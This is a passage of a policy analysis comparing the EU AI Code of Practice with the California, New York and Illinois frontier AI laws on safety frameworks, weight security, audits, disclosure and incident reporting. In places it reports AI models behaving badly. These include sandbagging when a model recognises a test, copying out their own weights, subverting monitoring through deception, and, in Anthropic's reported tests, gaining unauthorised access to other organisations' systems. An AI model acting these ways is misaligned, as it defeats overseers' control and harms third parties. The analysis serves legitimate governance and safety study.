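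Supporters of a narrow definition can also argue that specialists in catastrophic risk are scarce and should concentrate on irreversible disasters, since other laws already deal with fraud and discrimination. This is a good argument for leaving out most everyday harms, but not for every omission. An attack that a human hacker directs can kill as many people as one that a model carries out alone, and laws against hacking do not require the model's developer to look for the danger in advance.

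Bills with the narrow definition have attracted political support, though the definition may not be the reason. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a 29 to 8 vote for final approval in the California Senate, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. But the legislatures had also passed SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act, and only the governors objected. Those bills contained other burdens that the final laws lack, including New York's ban on deployment, so a somewhat broader definition might have been acceptable in an otherwise light law.

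The main argument for a broad definition is that AI can do serious damage without killing anyone. The Legal Examiner, a legal news site, describes lawsuits over an insurer's automated denial of claims and over layoffs in which Meta allegedly used AI to choose whom to dismiss. It points out that Illinois's incident-reporting duty covers neither. But the layoffs suit relies on existing discrimination and labour laws, and a broader definition in a frontier AI law might not help much with such cases, because employers and insurers can cause these harms with ordinary software. Even the EU's definition would exclude harms that are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

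A broad definition is more useful for dangers that only very capable models create and that legislators did not foresee. The EU Code requires signatories to look for such dangers, whereas the state legislatures would have to amend their lists to cover them. But a company has little incentive to declare that its own product poses an additional systemic risk. The AI Office can question the company's decision, but it can do so effectively only if it knows enough about the model to recognise which risks the company has left out.

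The EU's combination of four fixed risks with an open search seems better than either method alone, because it gives developers a definite minimum without treating the list as complete. The states could close their most serious gap without an open search by extending their cyberattack clause to attacks in which a model gives expert-level assistance to a person. Their weapons clause already covers such assistance.

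## What a safety framework must contain and who checks it

Once a developer knows which harms to look for, it has to write down how it will assess and limit them. The EU Code and the state laws require this safety framework to cover much the same subjects, but they differ more on how good the developer's methods must be and whether anyone outside the company has to check them.

### The required contents

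*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a general statement of a company's values would not be enough. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific on most subjects, and the table compares the main ones. Some of the EU entries are duties that the Code imposes outside the framework.

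| Subject | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | The developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Assessment | Lighter tests at set points in a model's life, and a full assessment before release | How the developer assesses models against its thresholds |
| Mitigation | The safeguards needed at each tier | How the developer applies safeguards after its assessments |
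| Model weights | A security goal and a list of protections | Practices against unauthorised modification or transfer |
| Internal governance | Defined responsibilities at every level of the company | Practices to ensure that staff carry out the framework |
| Outside experts | Whether and how outsiders influence decisions to proceed, plus external evaluation | How the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
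| Internal use | Part of the general decision to develop, release or use a model | A separate topic, including models that circumvent oversight |
| Updating | Assessment of the framework at least every 12 months after release | Review at least once a year |

The state laws also require the framework to describe how the developer incorporates technical standards and industry best practice, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

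A tier in the EU Code is a level of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyber offence, a signatory might set one tier for a model that can find flaws in small programs and a higher one for a model that can break into a well-defended network without help. A signatory must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. A company that expects to cross a tier within six months therefore has to consider the necessary safeguards while there is still time to build them.

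The state laws don't require such a forecast, nor do they require developers to set measurable thresholds. A developer could define its biological threshold as the point where a model gives meaningful help to a terrorist, without naming a test for whether a model has reached it.

The EU Code describes a governance structure that a signatory can adopt to be presumed compliant. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the work and must not also run research or products. Someone like a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. The state laws leave the structure to the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found in November 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, that some companies'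 frameworks mentioned no internal or external audit function and that others had no public framework at all. California now requires large developers to have a framework, but the framework does not have to provide for an internal audit.

The state laws are more explicit about internal use. They require a framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight, for example by hiding flaws in software it writes for its developer. The EU Code also forbids a signatory from using a model whose risks it has not found acceptable, but it requires the full assessment only before release to the market or when circumstances change materially. A signatory that kept a model in-house for a year could rely on lighter tests unless the results showed that a more thorough assessment was needed.

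The yearly reviews also differ. A signatory must assess whether its framework will still be adequate for the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record each time it failed to follow the framework, with the reasons, and plan how to correct any problem that could recur. A serious incident or near miss can require this assessment sooner. The state laws require a developer to review its framework and update it "as appropriate", but not to list its failures.

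### Where New York asks for more

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. Gluck suggests that changing "approaches" to "handles" may have no practical effect, and she is probably right. But her comparison omits "in detail", which matters more. Illinois, the last of the three states to legislate, used California's wording.

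New York's act does not define "in detail". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge and refer worrying results to senior management. That arguably describes an approach, but New York's regulator could reasonably ask which tests the developer uses, what score counts as worrying, who decides, and what happens to the release in the meantime.

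New York's new office could probably use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail it expects. The statute also mentions a possible rule requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office, which would let its staff compare them and ask why one developer explains its thresholds in ten pages and another in a paragraph. The office does not have to make either rule, and until it does, developers will have to judge for themselves what "in detail" means.

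### Meeting a standard or keeping a promise

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the process.

The EU Code sets standards for the evaluations used in this process, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They must be accurate in the test setting, be a good guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and produce consistent results when others repeat them. Testers must also make a serious effort to bring out the model's full abilities, which the EU Code calls elicitation, because a model can fail a test if it is prompted badly or if it recognises the test and deliberately does worse. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do. For example, if a criminal group could give the model hacking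 tools and fine-tune it on stolen data, testing the ordinary chatbot would not be enough.

The EU Code also requires adequate resources for model evaluations. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since it may show abilities that are hidden in the public version. They need relevant expertise, and a doctorate or three years' work in the field can indicate this. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

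The EU Code requires signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use it.

After the analysis, the signatory compares each risk with its acceptance criteria. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model, and users who bypass the safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must then give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

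Each signatory still writes its own criteria. The EU Code sets no maximum probability of disaster, so two signatories could make different decisions about equally dangerous models. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The EU's advantage over the states is that a signatory must explain why its criteria are good enough, and the AI Office can disagree.

The state laws mainly require a developer to follow its own framework, and METR notes that violating it can bring a substantial fine. Gluck points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to assessments but require no specific test. The same is true of Illinois's law.

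Suppose a large developer's framework gives an outside team four weeks to test every new model's hacking ability, but the developer allows only one week because it is rushing to match a rival. It has broken its framework, and therefore state law, even if the model proves harmless. If the framework had promised only appropriate testing, an attorney general would find a violation much harder to prove. The wording matters less in the EU if the developer has signed the EU Code, because the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable length for most evaluations. The developer would need a good explanation for allowing only one week.

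### One duty in four texts: securing model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. All four texts address this danger, but only the EU Code specifies how well a developer must protect the weights.

A signatory to the EU Code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes the outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The insiders include AI models, which might try to copy out their own weights.

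The security goal must also cover any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do. The EU Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but a developer whose model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities would struggle to justify leaving them out, since foreign governments would probably want such a model.

The EU Code then lists protections for the weights. The signatory must keep a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypt them in storage and transit as appropriate, and set up alerts for attempts to copy them to devices outside its control. It must check at least every six months who has access, and carry out background checks on staff who could obtain it. It may replace any listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. The whole duty ends if the signatory publishes or securely deletes the weights. It does not apply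 to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

In a single clause, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The clause does not name a particular attacker or set a minimum level of protection. New York repeats the clause but requires a detailed description. Illinois kept California's version, which will apply there from 2028, and added an auditor to check whether the developer has complied.

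Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights to a personal laptop and no alert sounds. A signatory to the EU's code of practice would have to show that it had an alert system or an equally effective alternative. In California, a developer that promised alerts in its framework and never installed them has broken the law, but one that promised only reasonable security could argue that it complied. In New York, that second developer might already be in breach for describing its security too briefly. The Illinois auditor could discover the missing alerts before anyone took the weights, but only if the framework had promised alerts.

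### Independent evaluators in the EU

The EU Code normally requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the signatory, to test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. An ordinary fee need not create such dependence, but an organisation that earned most of its income from one developer might not qualify.

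Outside evaluators have often had only limited access to the models they test, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU Code requires signatories to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing resources. In METR's reading, a developer should bring in external evaluators for each new model, and again at least every six months for its most capable ones.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data, signatories may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. Signatories normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

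A signatory may omit external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of last year's model would often qualify, but a new flagship model usually would not, because developers release flagships when they can do more than earlier models.

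The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, but models already on the market before July 2025 can qualify without one. The signatory must know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could compare each new model with the one before and dismiss each small increase in ability as immaterial, even if the increases added up to a considerable one. The EU Code does not expressly forbid this, but the developer has to justify the comparison to the AI Office, which could ask for a comparison with an earlier model.

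The other exception is for a signatory that looks for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible because failing to find an evaluator makes a release harder to justify, so developers have less reason to search half-heartedly.

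### Disclosure in two states and an audit in the third

California and New York require a large developer only to disclose how it uses third parties, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The disclosure may still have some effect, since customers and journalists can see which companies let outsiders test their models.

Illinois has the same disclosure rules and also requires a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies as the first such requirement in US law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a step from transparency to independent verification, though the audit's scope is fairly limited.

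The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and misleading statements. Incident reporting and employee protection are in other sections, so the audit covers them only as far as the framework does.

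The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. METR classifies the audit as procedural because the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

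This is the best reading, although procedure and safety overlap somewhat. The section also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking a developer's claim that its model cannot help make a biological weapon would have to look at some of the evidence for that claim. Even then, the question would be whether the developer misled anyone, and a reasonable statement made in good faith is lawful even if it is wrong.

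An EU evaluator and an Illinois auditor could easily reach different conclusions about the same company. Suppose a developer's framework relies on an outdated hacking test, which its staff run as promised. The auditor could find full compliance, and an external evaluator using better methods could find that the model is dangerous. If another developer tests its models very well but skips the risk officer's sign-off that its framework requires, the auditor should notice, but the evaluator would have no reason to.

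The EU Code does not require an equivalent yearly audit by an outsider. It relies on the signatory's assessment of its own compliance, on external assurance "as appropriate", and on the AI Office. A regime with both external evaluation and an Illinois-style audit would catch more problems than a regime with only one of them.

The Illinois rules on independence are sound but incomplete. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically.

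The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the work to take place on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Without notes, an auditor may struggle to support a serious criticism. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which are much better developed for company accounts than for AI safety frameworks.

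California turned to outside checking in 2026 as well. SB 813 concerns voluntary verification bodies, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors. Executive Order N-9-26 set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations. A voluntary scheme is easier for companies to accept, but those that most need checking can decline to join. A registry could make auditors easier to find, including for the work that Illinois will require, but a listing does not prove competence. Finding enough competent people may be harder than passing the laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, co-written by Ziosi, a former vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code, concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

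### Do self-written frameworks reward vague promises?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to a named test, a pass mark and a deadline can be punished for failing to meet any of these commitments, while almost anything it does would be consistent with a promise to take suitable measures where appropriate. The most careful company, with the most specific framework, therefore takes the greatest legal risk. The Illinois audit could strengthen this incentive, because a vague framework is easier to comply with and so more likely to get a favourable report.

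The Carnegie report defends letting companies write their own frameworks. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules adopted too early could lock in ineffective methods, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. Companies also have much of the technical expertise. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government verifies their claims. On this view, the law should first produce better information on which to base later rules.

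This is a good argument for letting companies choose their methods, but it does not fully answer the objection. Government can verify that a company ran a named test and that the model scored below a stated limit, but it can verify very little about a promise to act responsibly. A law could let companies choose any test they liked and still require them to name it.

Other parts of the state laws reduce the problem somewhat. A developer that has already published a detailed framework must publicly justify any material change, which makes it awkward to replace clear promises with vague ones. The ban on misleading statements limits how far a developer can advertise strict safeguards while committing to weak ones. An attorney general could also argue that an extremely vague framework does not describe an approach at all. Even a weak framework gives outsiders something to criticise. AI Frontiers'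 *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observed that several companies had yet to release any framework and that many of the documents published with new models omitted safety evaluations.

The objection is most serious in California. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape SB 53, but no California agency has the broad rulemaking power of New York's new office. New York can therefore deal with vague frameworks more easily, if the office is willing to reject them.

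The EU Code also uses many vague terms, such as "appropriate" and "adequate", but their effect is different because they are part of the standard the company must meet. The AI Office may find that a signatory's measures were not appropriate, so signatories have a reason to do more than the minimum. The vagueness also leaves companies that are trying to comply unsure of what is required. The states could avoid much of that uncertainty, and still let developers write their own frameworks, by adopting the EU Code's requirement that risk thresholds be measurable.

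## What is published and what goes only to regulators

The state laws require large developers to post their frameworks online. The EU Code requires signatories to send theirs to the AI Office but sometimes lets them publish nothing, in which case outsiders can't read a vague framework and criticise it. In both the EU and the three states, incident reports go to the authorities, not the public.

### What the state laws make public

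Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the report to include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise the results of its risk assessments, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

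All of this can go into a system card, the longer technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. New York accepts a system card too, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so one document can serve both states. Illinois also requires large developers to use a machine-readable format, as Latham & Watkins notes, which should make companies easier to compare.

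However, the public gets only summaries of the assessments. A developer could report that a model stayed below its biological threshold without publishing the test questions, the scores or the evaluators' own account.

SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish. A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers do not need official approval before redacting and do not have to file the unredacted text with the state, so California's Attorney General would normally see the same redacted version as the public, at least until an investigation began.

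A developer might redact from its published framework the hacking-test score that would trigger stronger safeguards. This might be necessary if attackers could exploit the score. But the redaction could also hide a threshold set too high for any model to reach, and readers would have to trust the developer's justification.

### What the states keep confidential

Large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of internal-use risk, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law, along with incident reports and reports from employees who raise concerns. The exemption covers only disclosure by the state, so a company may still publish its own filings.

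California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on public access. The legislature found that these documents could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if they became public. This fairly narrow justification does not mention trade secrets, although other parts of the Act protect them, or the idea that companies are more candid in private.

Under SB 53, Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't list internal-use summaries among the material they may share, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could show them even to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. New York expressly allows its new office to share such summaries with other agencies,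 including its Attorney General. New York's rule is better, because these summaries may be a state's main source of information about models that a company never releases.

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois resemble company registrations and contain nothing about the safety of any model. New York requires a large developer to list its business names and addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who has owned 5% or more of it in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years or when its ownership changes. Illinois requires a yearly statement with similar details and designated contacts. The ownership details could help a regulator work out whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

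From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one on reports from employees. Both go to the legislature and the Governor in anonymised, aggregated form. New York's office begins its incident reports in January 2028 and may recommend changes to the Act. Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few large developers, and any account detailed enough to be useful might well identify the company. New York's office could also use its rulemaking power to make developers publish more after an incident.

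### What the EU Code sends to the AI Office

Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office. Before placing a systemic-risk model on the market, they also send a model report covering its architecture, capabilities and risks. The AI Act requires the Commission to respect confidentiality, including that of trade secrets.

According to METR, a signatory must publish a summary of either document only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Publication might be necessary if a model had a weakness that companies building on it needed to guard against. If only the developer could fix the weakness, a signatory could argue that informing the AI Office was enough. The signatory makes this judgement first, and it has an interest in deciding that publication is unnecessary.

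The EU regulator therefore knows more than US state regulators, but the EU public is entitled to less information than the public in those states. Europeans can still read whatever a company posts to comply with California law, so SB 53 partly makes up for the EU Code's weak publication duty.

| Document | Recipient | Timing | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (state laws) | Public | In force in California since January 2026; material changes within 30 days | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal requirements |
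| Transparency report (state laws) | Public | By the model's release | Same grounds |
| Internal-use summary (state laws) | State authority | Normally every three months | No published version |
| Incident report (state laws) | State authority | Within hours or days | No published version |
| Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | State authority | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | None specified; the states publish lists of filers |
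| Audit report (Illinois) | Public, state agency and Attorney General | Within 30 days of receipt, from 2028 | Appropriate redactions; officials may ask to see the full text |
| Yearly incident report (California, New York) | Legislature and Governor | From 2027 in California, 2028 in New York | Company names, trade secrets and security details |
| Framework (EU Code) | AI Office | When adopted or updated | Normally none |
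| Model report (EU Code) | AI Office | Before the model reaches the market | Normally none |
| Summary of framework or model report (EU Code) | Public | If needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic already had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to manage severe risks, and it wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for its legal commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that Anthropic was the first company to create such an alternative, that the framework was weaker than the policy, and that it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment.

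Calvin's description does not necessarily imply a violation of SB 53. The law requires a framework to cover internal use, but a company only has to describe its approach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework, but not for breaking other policies it has published. If Anthropic skipped a step that appeared only in its voluntary policy, the Attorney General would have to show another violation, such as a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Readers still need both the framework and the voluntary policy to understand what Anthropic intends to do.

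### What Anthropic's redacted risk report left out

Anthropic also publishes risk reports under its voluntary policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions and includes an appendix on how Anthropic monitors their internal use. The report therefore discloses much about a subject that SB 53 requires developers to cover only in a confidential summary.

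The public version contained some unflattering information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological content. The company had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

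In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report using Anthropic's internal version (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

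The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the redacted report could follow the argument for low risk but would probably have placed too much trust in the monitoring, which was part of that argument. Since the review, that reader knows that the monitoring is weaker but still cannot examine the examples.

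The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR found a different sort of gap between the public and private versions of the report's section on AI research. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

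The public sentence was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it left out how close that was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. The omission mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would be hard to apply here because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

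### The case for publication

Supporters of publication argue that it lets outsiders find mistakes that a company's own staff have missed or prefer not to discuss. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also values letting independent experts criticise companies, but objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

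Calvin's criticism supports the argument for publication. He compared Anthropic's commitments in different documents, and its chief executive answered him in public. But the most important discoveries about the August report came from reviewers who had seen more than the public version. Outsiders can notice weak promises in published documents, but they usually need deeper access to check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions.

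Preparing for such access can reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth because it had missed a set of tests with internet access, and the company found the case only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

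Publication might also improve developers' practices through competition. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises standards by showing rivals that responsible development is possible. But rivals can copy a weak document just as easily. If Calvin is right about the compliance framework, its publication also showed other developers how little they might promise about internal use in their own frameworks.

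Investors also have reasons to read these documents. Anthropic had filed an S-1, the registration statement for a public sale of shares, by the end of October 2026. An investor might worry about a safety failure that could lead to lawsuits or delay a product. The same investor might welcome news that AI was doubling the speed of the company's research, so shareholders will not necessarily push for caution.

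### The case for confidential filing

Companies may be more candid when they do not expect the public to read what they write. Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was franker than its published one, which is some evidence for this. Anthropic gave the private estimate to METR, an organisation that publishes its conclusions. Companies can evidently be candid with a recipient that publishes its conclusions, provided they can protect particular details.

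Security is a better reason for withholding some of the evidence. Examples of behaviour that Anthropic's monitoring had missed might show an attacker how to avoid detection, and a future model could learn the same thing from published text. This would justify withholding the examples, but not giving readers a more favourable impression of the monitoring than the examples support.

Trade secrets are harder to assess, because outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects valuable research or avoids embarrassment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since helping rivals move faster could increase the danger. But METR also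 found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would be useful for more people to examine it.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore judge how much they were taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

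SB 53 contains no comparable check. Developers must explain their own redactions, but nobody who has seen the full text has to tell the public whether the redacted parts would change a reader's mind. Illinois comes closer because it will require developers to publish the findings of auditors who have seen the unredacted versions, though those findings may also be redacted. California could add a modest safeguard without releasing confidential files by having Cal OES state each year whether companies' public accounts of internal-use risk are consistent with the summaries they file.

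## Reporting safety incidents

Frameworks and risk summaries mostly describe what might go wrong, so regulators depend on incident reports to learn what has actually happened. Under the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents". The state laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category that covers far fewer events.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

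Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires a provider to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The provider must also describe possible corrective measures and inform national authorities where appropriate.

The Act's definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, although providers of models have to apply it too. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

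- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough for a serious incident, which is far below the state laws' threshold for catastrophic risk. The word "indirectly" widens the definition further. If a doctor relied on a model's wrong advice about a dose and the patient died, the provider might have to report it even though a human made the final decision. But the harm must have happened, so there would be no serious incident if a pharmacist noticed the mistake in time.

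DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised it for this. The Act does not specify how costly damage must be to count as serious, for example, and the definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the EU Code gives signatories a deadline for reporting serious breaches, and that the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat them as serious incidents.

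Signatories to the EU Code must keep reporting after their first report until they have resolved the incident. According to METR, the reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any patterns the signatory has found in its monitoring, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, so a provider has less reason to wait until its lawyers have settled who was at fault.

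### Critical safety incidents under the state laws

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. It can take four forms:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

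The deception category also requires that the model acted outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the only category that does not require anyone to have been harmed.

The state laws therefore leave out some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, a developer that had signed the EU Code would have to report the theft within five days. In California, the developer would not have to report it until somebody used the weights to injure or kill a person, and Cal OES might well have learned about it from the news by then.

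### Deadlines and recipients

| Regime | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No event specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same | AI Office |
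| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code, intermediate reports | Unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks | The first report | AI Office |
| EU Code, final report | Resolved incident | 60 days | Resolution of the incident | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Cal OES |
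| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably discovery | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably discovery | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |

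METR cites section 15(c) of the Illinois Act for both the 72-hour and the 24-hour limits. It presents the New York and Illinois duties as the same as California's but with a shorter deadline, which suggests that their deadlines also run from discovery of the incident.

The 24-hour rule only sets a shorter deadline for some critical safety incidents. It does not apply to an event that meets none of the four definitions of such an incident, even if a model is about to cause a fatal accident.

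When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. A developer might learn on Monday that something has gone wrong, find out on Wednesday that its model was involved, and conclude two weeks later that the event meets a legal definition. Under the EU Code, the period starts on Wednesday, and act legal notes that the two-day limit applies even to a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption. In California, the developer could argue that it did not discover a critical safety incident until it finished investigating. It would be most tempted to argue this in a deception case, where it has to judge both how the model behaved and how much the risk has increased. A cautious developer would count from the day it learned of its model's involvement, whichever jurisdiction's rules apply.

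The EU Code's fixed deadlines apply only to companies that have signed it. Others, such as Meta, must still report without undue delay, and would probably find it hard to justify taking much longer than the Code allows.

### The Hugging Face incident

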